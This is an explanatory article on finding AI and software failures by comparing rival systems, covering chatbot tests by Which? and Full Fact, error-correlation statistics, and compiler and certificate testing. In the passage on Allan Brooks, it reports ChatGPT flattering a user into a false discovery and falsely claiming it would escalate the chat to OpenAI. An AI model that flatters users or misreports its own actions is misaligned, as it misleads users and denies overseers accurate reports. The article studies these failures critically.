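# Comparing Rival AI Systems to Discover Their Failures

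## What comparing AI systems can reveal

Comparing AI systems means asking two or more of them the same question and examining where their answers conflict. Software engineers call the general method differential testing, and William McKeeman used it in the 1990s on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The method also suits chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, because rival companies develop them and sell them for much the same purposes. When two of them give answers that cannot both be correct, at least one has failed, and the company that develops or sells it may not know.

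In September 2025 the consumer organisation Which? asked several AI products, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" An Isa is a British savings account with tax-free returns, and the most a person could pay in each year was £20,000. According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. A saver who asked only ChatGPT would have had no reason to doubt the advice, but one who also asked Gemini would have seen two different allowances and could have looked up the official limit.

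### The test oracle problem

Which? had planted the error, so its staff knew the right answer before they read the replies, unlike a saver who believes the allowance is £25,000. Software testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. The difficulty of obtaining one is known as the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. The function may be partial, giving no verdict on some inputs. The paper also defines an ideal oracle, which covers every input and always gives the right answer, but adds that nobody can know this "ground truth" except in the most trivial cases. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to check the outputs by hand, which is expensive.

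The oracle, or means of checking an output, is simple for a program that squares numbers, because a tester can multiply the input by itself and compare. But a chatbot takes questions about tax, medicine and last night's hockey, and no specification lists the right answers. Its vendor can test it on questions with known answers, but only on those the vendor has thought of. In everyday use, the oracle is whatever the user happens to know. In McGill Library's *Don’t Believe Everything AI Tells You* (2026), the writer asked an AI tool who led the National Hockey League in overtime goals, and it confidently reported a six-way tie at three goals each. He caught the mistake only because he follows the Montreal Canadiens and thought to ask about one of their players, Cole Caufield.

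A second chatbot can stand in for some of this missing knowledge. Suppose a user accepts ChatGPT's answer whenever Gemini's agrees with it, and investigates otherwise. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. As an oracle, the agreement rule is unsound because both chatbots may give the same wrong answer, and incomplete because Gemini may be wrong when ChatGPT is right, in which case the user investigates a correct answer. Still, the rule needs no specification or expert, and it works on any question both chatbots will answer, including questions no tester anticipated.

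### What a user can and cannot see

Two systems, A and B, can produce five outcomes on a factual question. Some examples below come from the Which? test and others from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing ChatGPT, three Gemini models and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, with neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months.

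| Outcome | Example | What the user sees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Gemini and Perplexity both correct the Isa allowance | Agreement | Laughlin |
| Only A wrong | ChatGPT (A) misses the Isa error and Gemini (B) corrects it | Conflict | Laughlin |
| Only B wrong | Meta AI (B) overlooks that some broadband providers have not signed a voluntary speed code; Gemini (A) does not | Conflict | Laughlin |
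| Both wrong, different answers | For a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia, Grok's answer is people leaving Crimea and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is the Burning Man festival in Nevada | Conflict | Full Fact |
| Both wrong, same answer | Grok and ChatGPT both identify a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real | Agreement | Full Fact |

The user sees only the third column. A disagreement, meaning answers that cannot all be correct, proves that at least one system is wrong but does not show which one. In the Armenian case, a user who rejected Grok's answer and accepted Gemini's would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The last two rows are shared errors, where the systems are wrong on the same question, whether or not their answers match. The last row is also a false agreement because the wrong answers match, so the user sees what they would see if both systems were right.

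It is easy to find cases in these tests where the systems agree on a wrong answer. When Which? asked about compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight, every tool suggested that it was due only if the airline was at fault. In fact, to avoid paying, the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption, and it may still owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. Because every tool made the same error, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. When systems disagree, the majority can still be wrong, as when three of the five models Full Fact tested accepted the Ryanair picture.

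AI products sometimes make the same error because they use the same source. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that after a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) all repeated them as true. The companies had developed their products separately, but the answers on this question all relied on that one post.

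### Differences that are not disagreements

Two answers often differ without either being wrong. In *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, Vikati and Ong describe a search for the best no-fee travel credit card. ChatGPT recommended a Bank of America card, then a Chase card some hours later, and later still a Bilt card, while Google's AI Mode kept recommending a Discover card. Which card is best depends on the shopper's taste and circumstances, so there is no single correct answer to check these against.

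Policy differences can make outputs look even less alike. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI handled voters' questions. Around February 2, 2026, partway through the study, Google began replacing its written summaries on many election questions with a list of links, while ChatGPT kept writing answers. The two outputs had almost no words in common but did not contradict each other.

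Wrong answers that come from out-of-date information are harder to judge. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply was that it had not happened. Wired called this expected behaviour, since the model's training data ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes that. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5 and got a correct answer, because this time the product searched the web. They concluded that the fault lay in the automatic decision about when to search, and that this is a product defect for a company that advertises live search. This seems right, because old information excuses a wrong answer only to the extent that the answer states the information's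 date. Perplexity's reply to Wired correctly stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also dismissed the question's premise, which was up to date.

People also ask slightly different questions without realising it. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), two colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a certain programming setting could make the model reason for longer. One got a no and the other a yes. The author suspected the wording, the personal instructions stored in each account or the earlier conversation. A similar problem arises when researchers make models choose from fixed labels. A commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that one comparison of models had counted "true" and "mostly true" as a conflict, and had asked about a drone attack of May 2026 without offering "impossible to verify" as an answer. Lenz, a company that checks claims, now gives the models a short definition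 of each label so that they interpret the labels the same way.

The ChatGPT examples suggest that answers can also differ by chance, so that a product conflicts with itself. Testers usually deal with this by repeating their questions. The startup Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to paid and free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each service every question five times. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it has an interest in a high number. The figure also counts every question on which some conflict arose, so it doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

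### From a conflict to a repair

A true disagreement does some good only if it leads to a correction. That takes six steps:

1. A person puts the same question to a second system.
2. The person notices that the answers conflict.
3. Someone adjudicates, which means deciding which answer is right by evidence from outside the systems compared.
4. The person reports the failure to the vendor.
5. The vendor receives the report and reproduces the failure.
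6. The vendor fixes the underlying fault.

Access to a second AI system may not reveal the first one's failure if the user asks leading questions. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, ChatGPT's replies persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, over about three weeks that he had discovered a new mathematics capable of breaking modern encryption. Brooks had doubts and took the theory to Gemini, but his first prompts were leading. Gemini replied that such work, if viable, would show a mind "almost unprecedented in human history", so he saw no conflict between the two systems. On May 24 he opened a new chat and asked neutrally how likely it was that a claim of this kind was wrong. This time the reply put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%".

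Brooks then carried messages back and forth between the chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT replied that the theory was false. He had reached the truth, but the exchange was not strictly adjudication, because a chatbot's admission of error is poor evidence. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, shows why. The blogger had mentioned Maduro's capture in passing, months after the event, and ChatGPT denied it. When the blogger consulted Claude, it accepted that the capture had happened and attributed the denial to gaps in ChatGPT's training data. The blogger then gave ChatGPT a list of outlets that had reported the capture, including CNN, Al Jazeera and NPR, but ChatGPT dismissed the list. In May the blogger returned to another fact that ChatGPT had denied, the identity of New York's mayor. ChatGPT retracted its denial, then soon partly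 withdrew the retraction. Its denials and retractions did not track the facts, which anyone could check in the news reports.

Some questions have a clear authority. States United judged answers about voter registration deadlines against state election websites, because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it. Other questions need a lawyer or a doctor, so a user may notice that AI systems disagree but be unable to tell which is right.

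Reporting a failure to the company can be difficult. Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report itself, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the Brooks chats in full (Fortune, 2025), found that ChatGPT was not doing this. Futurism quotes him calling the replies "a bunch of false promises". A user who believed them would have left the failure unreported. Brooks also sent OpenAI a formal complaint. After several automatic responses, a member of the support staff acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards. Organisations do not always get a better response. When Which? contacted Perplexity about its results, it received an automated email saying that the message had been passed on, and heard nothing more.

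Even when a failure report reaches the vendor, the vendor may be unable to reproduce the failure. Google told Full Fact that it had retested the same claims on the Gemini website and that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. It also objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel. OpenAI raised a similar objection to the channel and added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections have some force, since a test through a developer channel may not match what ordinary users get. But a clean retest does not prove that the original failure never happened, because the web may already contain the answer by the time the vendor checks. ChatGPT's answer on Maduro changed within two days, and several models in Full Fact's trial began to answer correctly once the charity had published its article, often citing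 it.

That also makes the last step hard to judge. Finding a fact check of one fake photograph does not make a model better at recognising others. After Full Fact published its article on a false story about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok's answer no longer contained the original error but included a new one, that Mamdani was not the mayor.

### Why users might find what vendors miss

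A vendor can test its product millions of times and buy access to a rival's product to compare the two. But it still has to choose the questions, and users ask some that a test writer would be unlikely to think of, such as whether numbers that change over time can break encryption. Users also move between products. If someone gets contradictory answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, OpenAI and Google each have a record of only their own product's conversation, so only the user can see the conflict.

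People who use several chatbots plausibly come across failures that vendors have not noticed, but this is still a hypothesis. The cases above show that such discoveries happen, but not how often, and professional testers and journalists made most of them. Brooks and the blogger were ordinary users, and both already suspected a problem before they consulted a second chatbot. The hypothesis would fail if rival products mostly gave the same wrong answers, because users would see the products agree and get no warning of the error. Even if the products fail differently, vendors gain little unless people compare them without already knowing the answer and then tell someone who can act on what they find.

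## What agreement and disagreement prove

How much a comparison can reveal depends on how often rival systems are wrong on the same question. Finding that out takes experiments, but the rate of disagreement is enough to calculate a minimum for the systems' error rates, even if nobody knows the right answers. If each question has exactly one right answer, at least one system is wrong whenever two disagree. So if two systems disagree on a share d of the questions, their error rates add up to at least d, and the worse system's error rate is at least d/2. For example, if ChatGPT and Gemini gave conflicting answers to 10 of 100 factual questions, one of them would be wrong on at least five.

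The two error rates also can't differ by more than the disagreement rate, because one system can be right and the other wrong only where they disagree. If OpenAI knew from a graded test that ChatGPT gets 4% of these questions wrong, the 10% disagreement would mean that Gemini gets between 6% and 14% wrong.

When k systems answer the same question, at most one group of matching answers can be right, so the number of wrong answers is at least k minus the size of the largest group. Five different answers from five systems prove at least four errors, and a three-to-two split proves at least two. The real number may be higher. In Full Fact's Ryanair case, the split guaranteed only two errors, but there were three because the majority was wrong.

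Two systems that give the same answer to every question may be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, bases a theory of testing on the fact that disagreement rules out some combinations of scores but complete agreement rules out none.

### Alarms from totals alone

An observer can sometimes prove an error without seeing the individual answers. Suppose two systems judge the same 100 claims true or false, and one marks 80 true and the other marks 50 true. They must have disagreed on at least 30 claims, so at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more. If the observer requires both to be more than 85% accurate, at least one has failed that requirement, whatever the right answers are.

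*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the idea to language models that grade the outputs of other models. The method considers every possible count of each label in the answer key and checks whether all the graders could have met a required accuracy. If no set of counts makes this possible, at least one grader is below that accuracy. This alarm has no false positives, but it does not show which grader failed. Totals can also hide a conflict. Two graders might each prefer one model ten times and its rival ten times, yet disagree on all twenty comparisons. Only a question-by-question check would reveal this.

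However, the worked example in both papers doesn't seem to hold up. Two graders labelled 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two cannot both be more than 46% accurate on all three labels. But if the second grader made no mistakes, the first could have been right on all 4 pairs where the first answer was better, 10 of the 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties, which is over 55% on every label. The principle is sound, but these totals don't establish the 46% limit.

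All of these guarantees assume that a right answer exists. The 25 pairs came from a collection in which human experts agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. If every comparison has one right verdict, the experts were wrong on at least 10% of them on average. But some comparisons may have no right verdict, and Corrada-Emmanuel points out that logic alone cannot show which is the case. Nor can it show whether a right answer exists when chatbots recommend different credit cards.

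### How often two systems are wrong together

Proving that errors exist is less useful than knowing what share of them a comparison would expose. For that, one needs the rate at which both systems are wrong. Call the systems' error rates p₁ and p₂, and give each system a score of 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. If the errors were unrelated, both systems would be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of questions. The covariance of the two scores is the amount by which the real share exceeds this. The error correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

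Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of language models judging false claims, where the only possible error is to accept the claim. The algebra is the same for any set of questions.

The error rates also limit how often both systems can be wrong. Two systems cannot share more errors than the better one makes, so the rate at which both are wrong is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For example, two systems that are each wrong on 60% of questions must both be wrong on at least 20%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

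Suppose system A errs on 8% of yes/no questions and system B on 6%. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 questions in three cases: their errors are independent, ρ is 0.3, or A makes every error that B makes.

| Out of 1,000 yes/no questions | Independent errors | ρ = 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 24 | 60 |
| Only A wrong | 75 | 56 | 20 |
| Only B wrong | 55 | 36 | 0 |
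| Disagreements | 130 | 92 | 20 |
| Share of A's errors that B exposes | 94% | 70% | 25% |
| Share of B's errors that A exposes | 92% | 60% | 0% |

The last two rows give the exposed share, the fraction of one system's errors that the other reveals by disagreeing. On yes/no questions, it is 1 minus the ratio of the both-wrong rate to the first system's error rate. Gorbett and colleagues call this coverage and calculate it only for the more accurate system. That is B here, so their figure for the middle column would be 60%.

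With ρ at 0.3, B still exposes about 70% of A's errors, so comparison remains useful when errors are moderately correlated. But it misses about 30%, compared with 6% if the errors were independent. Agreement is evidence, though not proof, that A's answer is right, but correlation weakens that evidence. Before the comparison, A's answer has an 8% chance of being wrong. If B agrees, the chance falls to about 2.7%, whereas with independent errors it would fall to about 0.6%.

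If B disagrees, the chance that A is wrong rises to about 61%. This is a strong reason to check A's answer but a weak reason to believe B's, since B is wrong in the other 39% of conflicts. If users report all conflicts equally often, about six in ten of the disagreements they report to A's vendor would be real failures of A.

The disagreement row shows why the number of disagreements is a poor measure of quality. Disagreements become rarer as the errors overlap more, even though neither system has improved. In the middle column, A and B disagree on 9.2% of questions, but so would two systems that each err on 4.6% and never together, or two that each err on 30% and share most of their errors. For yes/no questions, the rate at which both systems are wrong equals their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate (for A and B, 7% − 4.6% = 2.4%). *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for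 the Weighted Majority Vote*, a 2020 paper on voting among classifiers, notes that the disagreement rate can be estimated from ungraded questions. A vendor would therefore need graded questions only to find the average error rate, which can't be calculated from disagreements.

The correlation is also easy to misread, because its maximum depends on the systems' error rates. For A and B it cannot exceed 0.86. If one system errs on 20% of questions and the other on 2%, the maximum is only 0.29, and at that value the weaker system also errs on every question the better one gets wrong, so it has no correct answers that would expose those errors. A reader could easily take 0.29 to mean that the two systems mostly failed separately. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of its maximum.

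A less correlated partner is not always better. Suppose A's vendor replaces B with system C, which errs on 15% of questions but has a correlation with A of only 0.1. C exposes 73% of A's errors, slightly more than B does. But C disagrees with A on about 19% of questions, and A is wrong in only 31% of those conflicts. The vendor would have to investigate twice as many conflicts as with B to find almost the same number of A's errors.

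Comparison can expose more errors when questions have more than two possible answers, because two systems that are both wrong may still disagree, as in the Armenian case. Errors stay hidden only when both systems give the same wrong answer. If A and B gave different wrong answers on half of their shared errors, B would expose 85% of A's errors instead of 70%. The 70% figure for yes/no questions is the worst case for a given rate of shared error.

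### What more systems add

A user might hope to overcome shared errors by asking more systems. One measure of the benefit is the effective number of votes, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrows from survey statistics. If k systems have an average pairwise error correlation of φ, the number is:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

Here φ is the correlation ρ from above, averaged over all pairs of systems. The formula comes from the variance of the systems' average score. Averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k. If every pair has correlation φ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k−1)φ times as large as it would be with independent scores, so the group is only as informative as a smaller number of independent systems. With φ at 0.3, three systems count as 1.9 independent votes, five as 2.3 and ten as 2.7. Adding more systems never raises the total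 above 1/φ, which here is 3.3.

The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, which might not hold if a group contained several versions of one company's model. Kohli therefore also uses a method that doesn't need this assumption, dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations (a number that grows as the systems' errors become more correlated). For the nine models in that study, both methods give about two votes.

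A single dissenting system is enough to raise an alarm, though, so an average isn't quite what matters for finding failures. On yes/no questions, comparison is sure to miss the errors where every system is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the frequency of such questions β, the all-wrong rate. Any method that picks one of the systems' answers, including a majority vote or a router that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, can be correct on at most 1−β of the questions, because where every answer is wrong, so is the one it picks. For A and B in the example, β is 2.4%, so even a perfect choice between them would be right only 97.6% of the time, against 94% for B alone. The limit does not cover a method that writes a new answer, which might be right when all its inputs are wrong.

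Chen proves that, for three or more systems, β cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations, which researchers report more often than β. The same equations give a small example. In both cases below, three systems answer 100 yes/no questions, each system is wrong on 10, and each pair is wrong together on 3.

| Questions out of 100 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 79 | 76 |
| Exactly one wrong | 12 | 21 |
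| Exactly two wrong | 9 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 3 |

Both cases have a pairwise correlation of 0.22 and an effective number of votes of 2.1, but β is zero in Case 1 and 3% in Case 2. A user who investigated every conflict would find all the errors in Case 1 but would miss 3 questions in Case 2 that every system got wrong. A user who followed the majority would get 9 wrong answers in Case 1 and 3 in Case 2. Which group of systems is better therefore depends on whether users investigate disagreements or settle them by vote. A study that reports only correlations, or only voting accuracy, does not show how many failures a comparison would reveal.

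The two cases also look the same to anyone without the answers. In both, the systems all agree on 79 questions and split two to one on 21, and if the errors are spread evenly, each system is the odd one out 7 times. Estimating β requires grading a sample of questions and counting those that every system got wrong. Such questions may be rare, so the sample has to be large. If 100 graded questions contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence).

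### Estimating error rates without the answers

Statisticians can nevertheless estimate error rates from ungraded answers by making assumptions about how the errors arise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the best-known method, which estimates how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true facts are unavailable.

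Their method alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each observer's error rates. It can start with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority's. Treating that guess as correct, it calculates how often each observer gives each answer when the truth is, say, "yes". It then uses these rates to revise the probability of each true answer, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) applies the same procedure to computer classifiers. Each classifier gets a table of probabilities, such as the probability that it answers "no" when the truth is "yes".

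The calculation assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one system's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. In symbols, the chance that systems i and j give answers a and b when the truth is Y is:

Pr(i answers a, j answers b | Y) = Pr(i answers a | Y) × Pr(j answers b | Y)

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this may nearly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or for algorithms that use different designs or independent sources of information.

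With three systems and yes/no questions, a simpler version of the idea can be worked out by hand. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two systems agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the agreement rate a₁₂ of systems 1 and 2 satisfies:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)

Three systems give three such equations and three unknown error rates. The solution for the first system is:

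p₁ = ½ − ½√((2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1))

Suppose systems 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, systems 1 and 3 on 66%, and systems 2 and 3 on 62%. The formula gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, without any graded questions. It assumes each system is right more often than wrong, because error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a related method for larger groups and proves that, under the usual independence assumptions, its estimates approach the true accuracies as the data grow.

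Shared errors can make the formula rank the best system as the worst. Suppose that systems 1 and 2 are copies of each other and err on the same 20% of questions, while system 3 errs independently on 5%. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with system 3 on 77% of questions. The formula then gives the copies an error rate of zero and system 3 an error rate of 23%, because system 3 disagrees with the other two.

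Without the independence assumption, there are more unknowns than equations. Three systems have seven unknown error rates (one for each system, one for each pair, and one for all three together) but only four measurable rates of agreement. Platanios and colleagues propose choosing the solution in which errors are as independent as possible. On two real data sets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth. One set came from a program that learned to classify noun phrases. By design, its classifiers used different evidence, with one looking at the spelling of a phrase and another at the words around it. Rival chatbots that have learned from much of the same text lack that advantage. For the two copies above, this method would return the same wrong answer, because an explanation with fully independent errors fits the agreement rates perfectly.

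These estimates are therefore least reliable when systems share errors, which is also when a vendor most needs to know how many errors comparison misses. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate an upper limit on shared error, but the real rate exceeded that limit for many pairs of models. Kohli found that better ways of combining votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

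### Contradictions that certify a shared error

A safer approach uses logic instead of assumptions about independence. If a system gives answers that contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a classifier that puts one item in two mutually exclusive categories has made a mistake. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints like this one to improve estimates of accuracy.

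Gorbett and colleagues turn this into a test for errors that two systems share. They write claims in pairs, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one claim in each pair is true, and ask each system about each claim separately. A system that accepts both claims must have accepted a false one. If two systems each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and an observer can be certain of this without knowing which claim it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

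In the paper's example, two systems judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both systems also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one system accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the paper calls a flip. If both systems flip, each accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller", so they agree and neither has contradicted itself.

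No further analysis of the same answers can recover these cases. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair where both systems gave the same consistent verdict turns a correct agreement into a shared error without changing either system's answers. Gorbett and colleagues use this argument to prove that the floor is the highest minimum anyone can guarantee without labels or further assumptions. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both systems accept a common claim. That share is close to 100% for two good systems, so the maximum is almost uninformative.

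The floor also depends on how consistent the systems are. A chatbot that tends to say yes to everything will often accept both claims, so the test will catch many of its errors. Training it to answer complementary claims consistently would remove the contradictions but not necessarily the mistakes. The floor could then fall to zero while the two systems still shared as many false beliefs as before. A falling floor therefore does not show progress on its own, since the errors may only have become harder to detect.

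The two claims in each pair must contradict each other. "The museum opens on Mondays" and "The museum closes on Mondays" can both be true, since a museum may open at ten and close at five. A system that accepts both claims about such a museum has made no error, so the guarantee fails. Comparisons of numbers are easy to pair correctly as long as the numbers differ. Questions about law or medicine are harder because they involve exceptions and conditions.

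The Which? question about flight compensation shows how a shared mistake can also be consistent. After the tools had all made the same error, a tester could have asked whether compensation might be due when the airline was not at fault. If every tool had said no, the answers would have been consistent and unanimous but wrong, and only someone who looked up the rules would have known. To find such errors, a vendor has to check some of the answers on which the systems agree. For systems A and B from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.3, about 27 of 1,000 randomly sampled agreed answers would be wrong.

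## Experiments with independently written programs

Programs are easier to compare than chatbots. An engineer can run rival programs on millions of inputs, compare their outputs automatically and, in some experiments, check each output against a trusted reference program. The engineer can then count how many failures comparison finds and how often separately written programs fail on the same input.

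### Testing compilers against each other

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes tests of C compilers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. A script generated random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and testing software compared what the translated programs printed. The engineers did not have to work out the right output in advance. If the outputs differed, or if a compiler crashed or ran forever, they had found a possible bug.

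Purely random text is a poor test of a compiler, which rejects it at once without running most of its own code. McKeeman's team therefore generated tests at seven levels of quality.

| Level | Test input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on a line that was too long |
| 2 | Valid C words and symbols in random order | One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000 |
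| 3 | Grammatically correct programs | One compiler reported an error in the valid expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | Programs that also declare their variables and match their types | Some programs ran, so the team could compare their outputs |
| 5 | Programs that also obey every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most programs ran, but many stopped early, usually on a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | The harness could discard false alarms |
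| 7 | Programs built around a partly written model | The programs printed enough for differences to show, and looked more like real code |

The false alarms arose because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, it does not define the result of shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, so two compilers can give different results without either being wrong. For the few tests whose outputs differed, the harness generated the same program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and it discarded the test if the program broke a rule.

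A generated program typically had 500 to 600 lines, almost all of them irrelevant to the bug. The harness tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept a change only if the failure remained. This usually left a program of a few lines, though it often took 10,000 or more compilations. The harness then put the short program in a script that recorded the compiler version and reran the test, so a developer could reproduce the failure immediately.

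Many developers did not want the bug reports. Typical replies were "Nobody would do that" and "That error is not important." McKeeman accepts that these complaints had some basis, since a team with a long list of known bugs gains little from a machine that keeps adding to it. He quotes the Oxford computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who told the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." Random testing also keeps finding the same bug until someone fixes it, so a person had to remove the duplicates. McKeeman recommends the method for software that has few known errors and whose developers want better tests.

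If a comparison compiler crashed or ran forever, the harness discarded the test, because reporting a rival's bugs was not the goal. Yet McKeeman writes that "Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers". Digital's testers therefore had little reason to report most of the bugs they found. OpenAI would be in a similar position if it tested ChatGPT against Gemini, but a person who relies on both products has reason to care about the failures of both.

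### Two later campaigns

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided most false alarms by using only test programs with a single correct meaning. To produce such programs, their generator, Csmith, has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour in the C standard. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

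LLVM's developers usually fixed a reported bug within a week and often within hours. Commercial vendors were less receptive, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the bad publicity the bugs might bring and to the researchers not being paying customers. The researchers mostly reported a few bugs to each commercial vendor and moved on. They also point out that common bugs can hide rare ones until the common ones are fixed, so a vendor that ignores early reports makes later bugs harder to find.

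The second campaign tested the software that browsers and other programs use to check a secure website's digital certificate, which is meant to prove that the site is genuine. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, collected 243,246 real certificates and randomly recombined their parts into more than 8 million artificial ones, called frankencerts. The programs that checked them disagreed in 208 distinct ways. By reading the source code, the researchers traced these disagreements to 15 root causes, several of them serious security flaws. A few discrepancies were harmless, because the standard leaves some decisions to the developer.

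In at least one case, a majority vote would have identified the wrong program as faulty. The standard permits an unusual chain of certificates that most of the programs rejected. MatrixSSL accepted the chain only because it ignored the relevant restriction, and GnuTLS was the only program that applied the restriction correctly.

In another case, GnuTLS, PolarSSL, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL all wrongly accepted certificates that were not valid for secure connections, such as one meant only for signing software. Comparing only those four would have revealed no conflict. Earlier versions of GnuTLS had made the necessary check, but its developers removed it after users with faulty certificates complained, because they needed GnuTLS to be compatible with rival programs that skipped the check.

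### The assumption of independent failure

Engineers have also built comparison into finished products. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

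Some systems used disagreement between programs as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Other engineers proposed testing safety software by running two versions and treating any output they agreed on as correct. All these uses assume that the versions rarely make the same mistake, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in an experiment published in 1986.

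Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to use simulated radar reflections to evaluate 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their results with a reference program's. Each case required 241 yes/no results, and a program failed the case if it got any of them wrong or crashed.

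Each version was very reliable. Six never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

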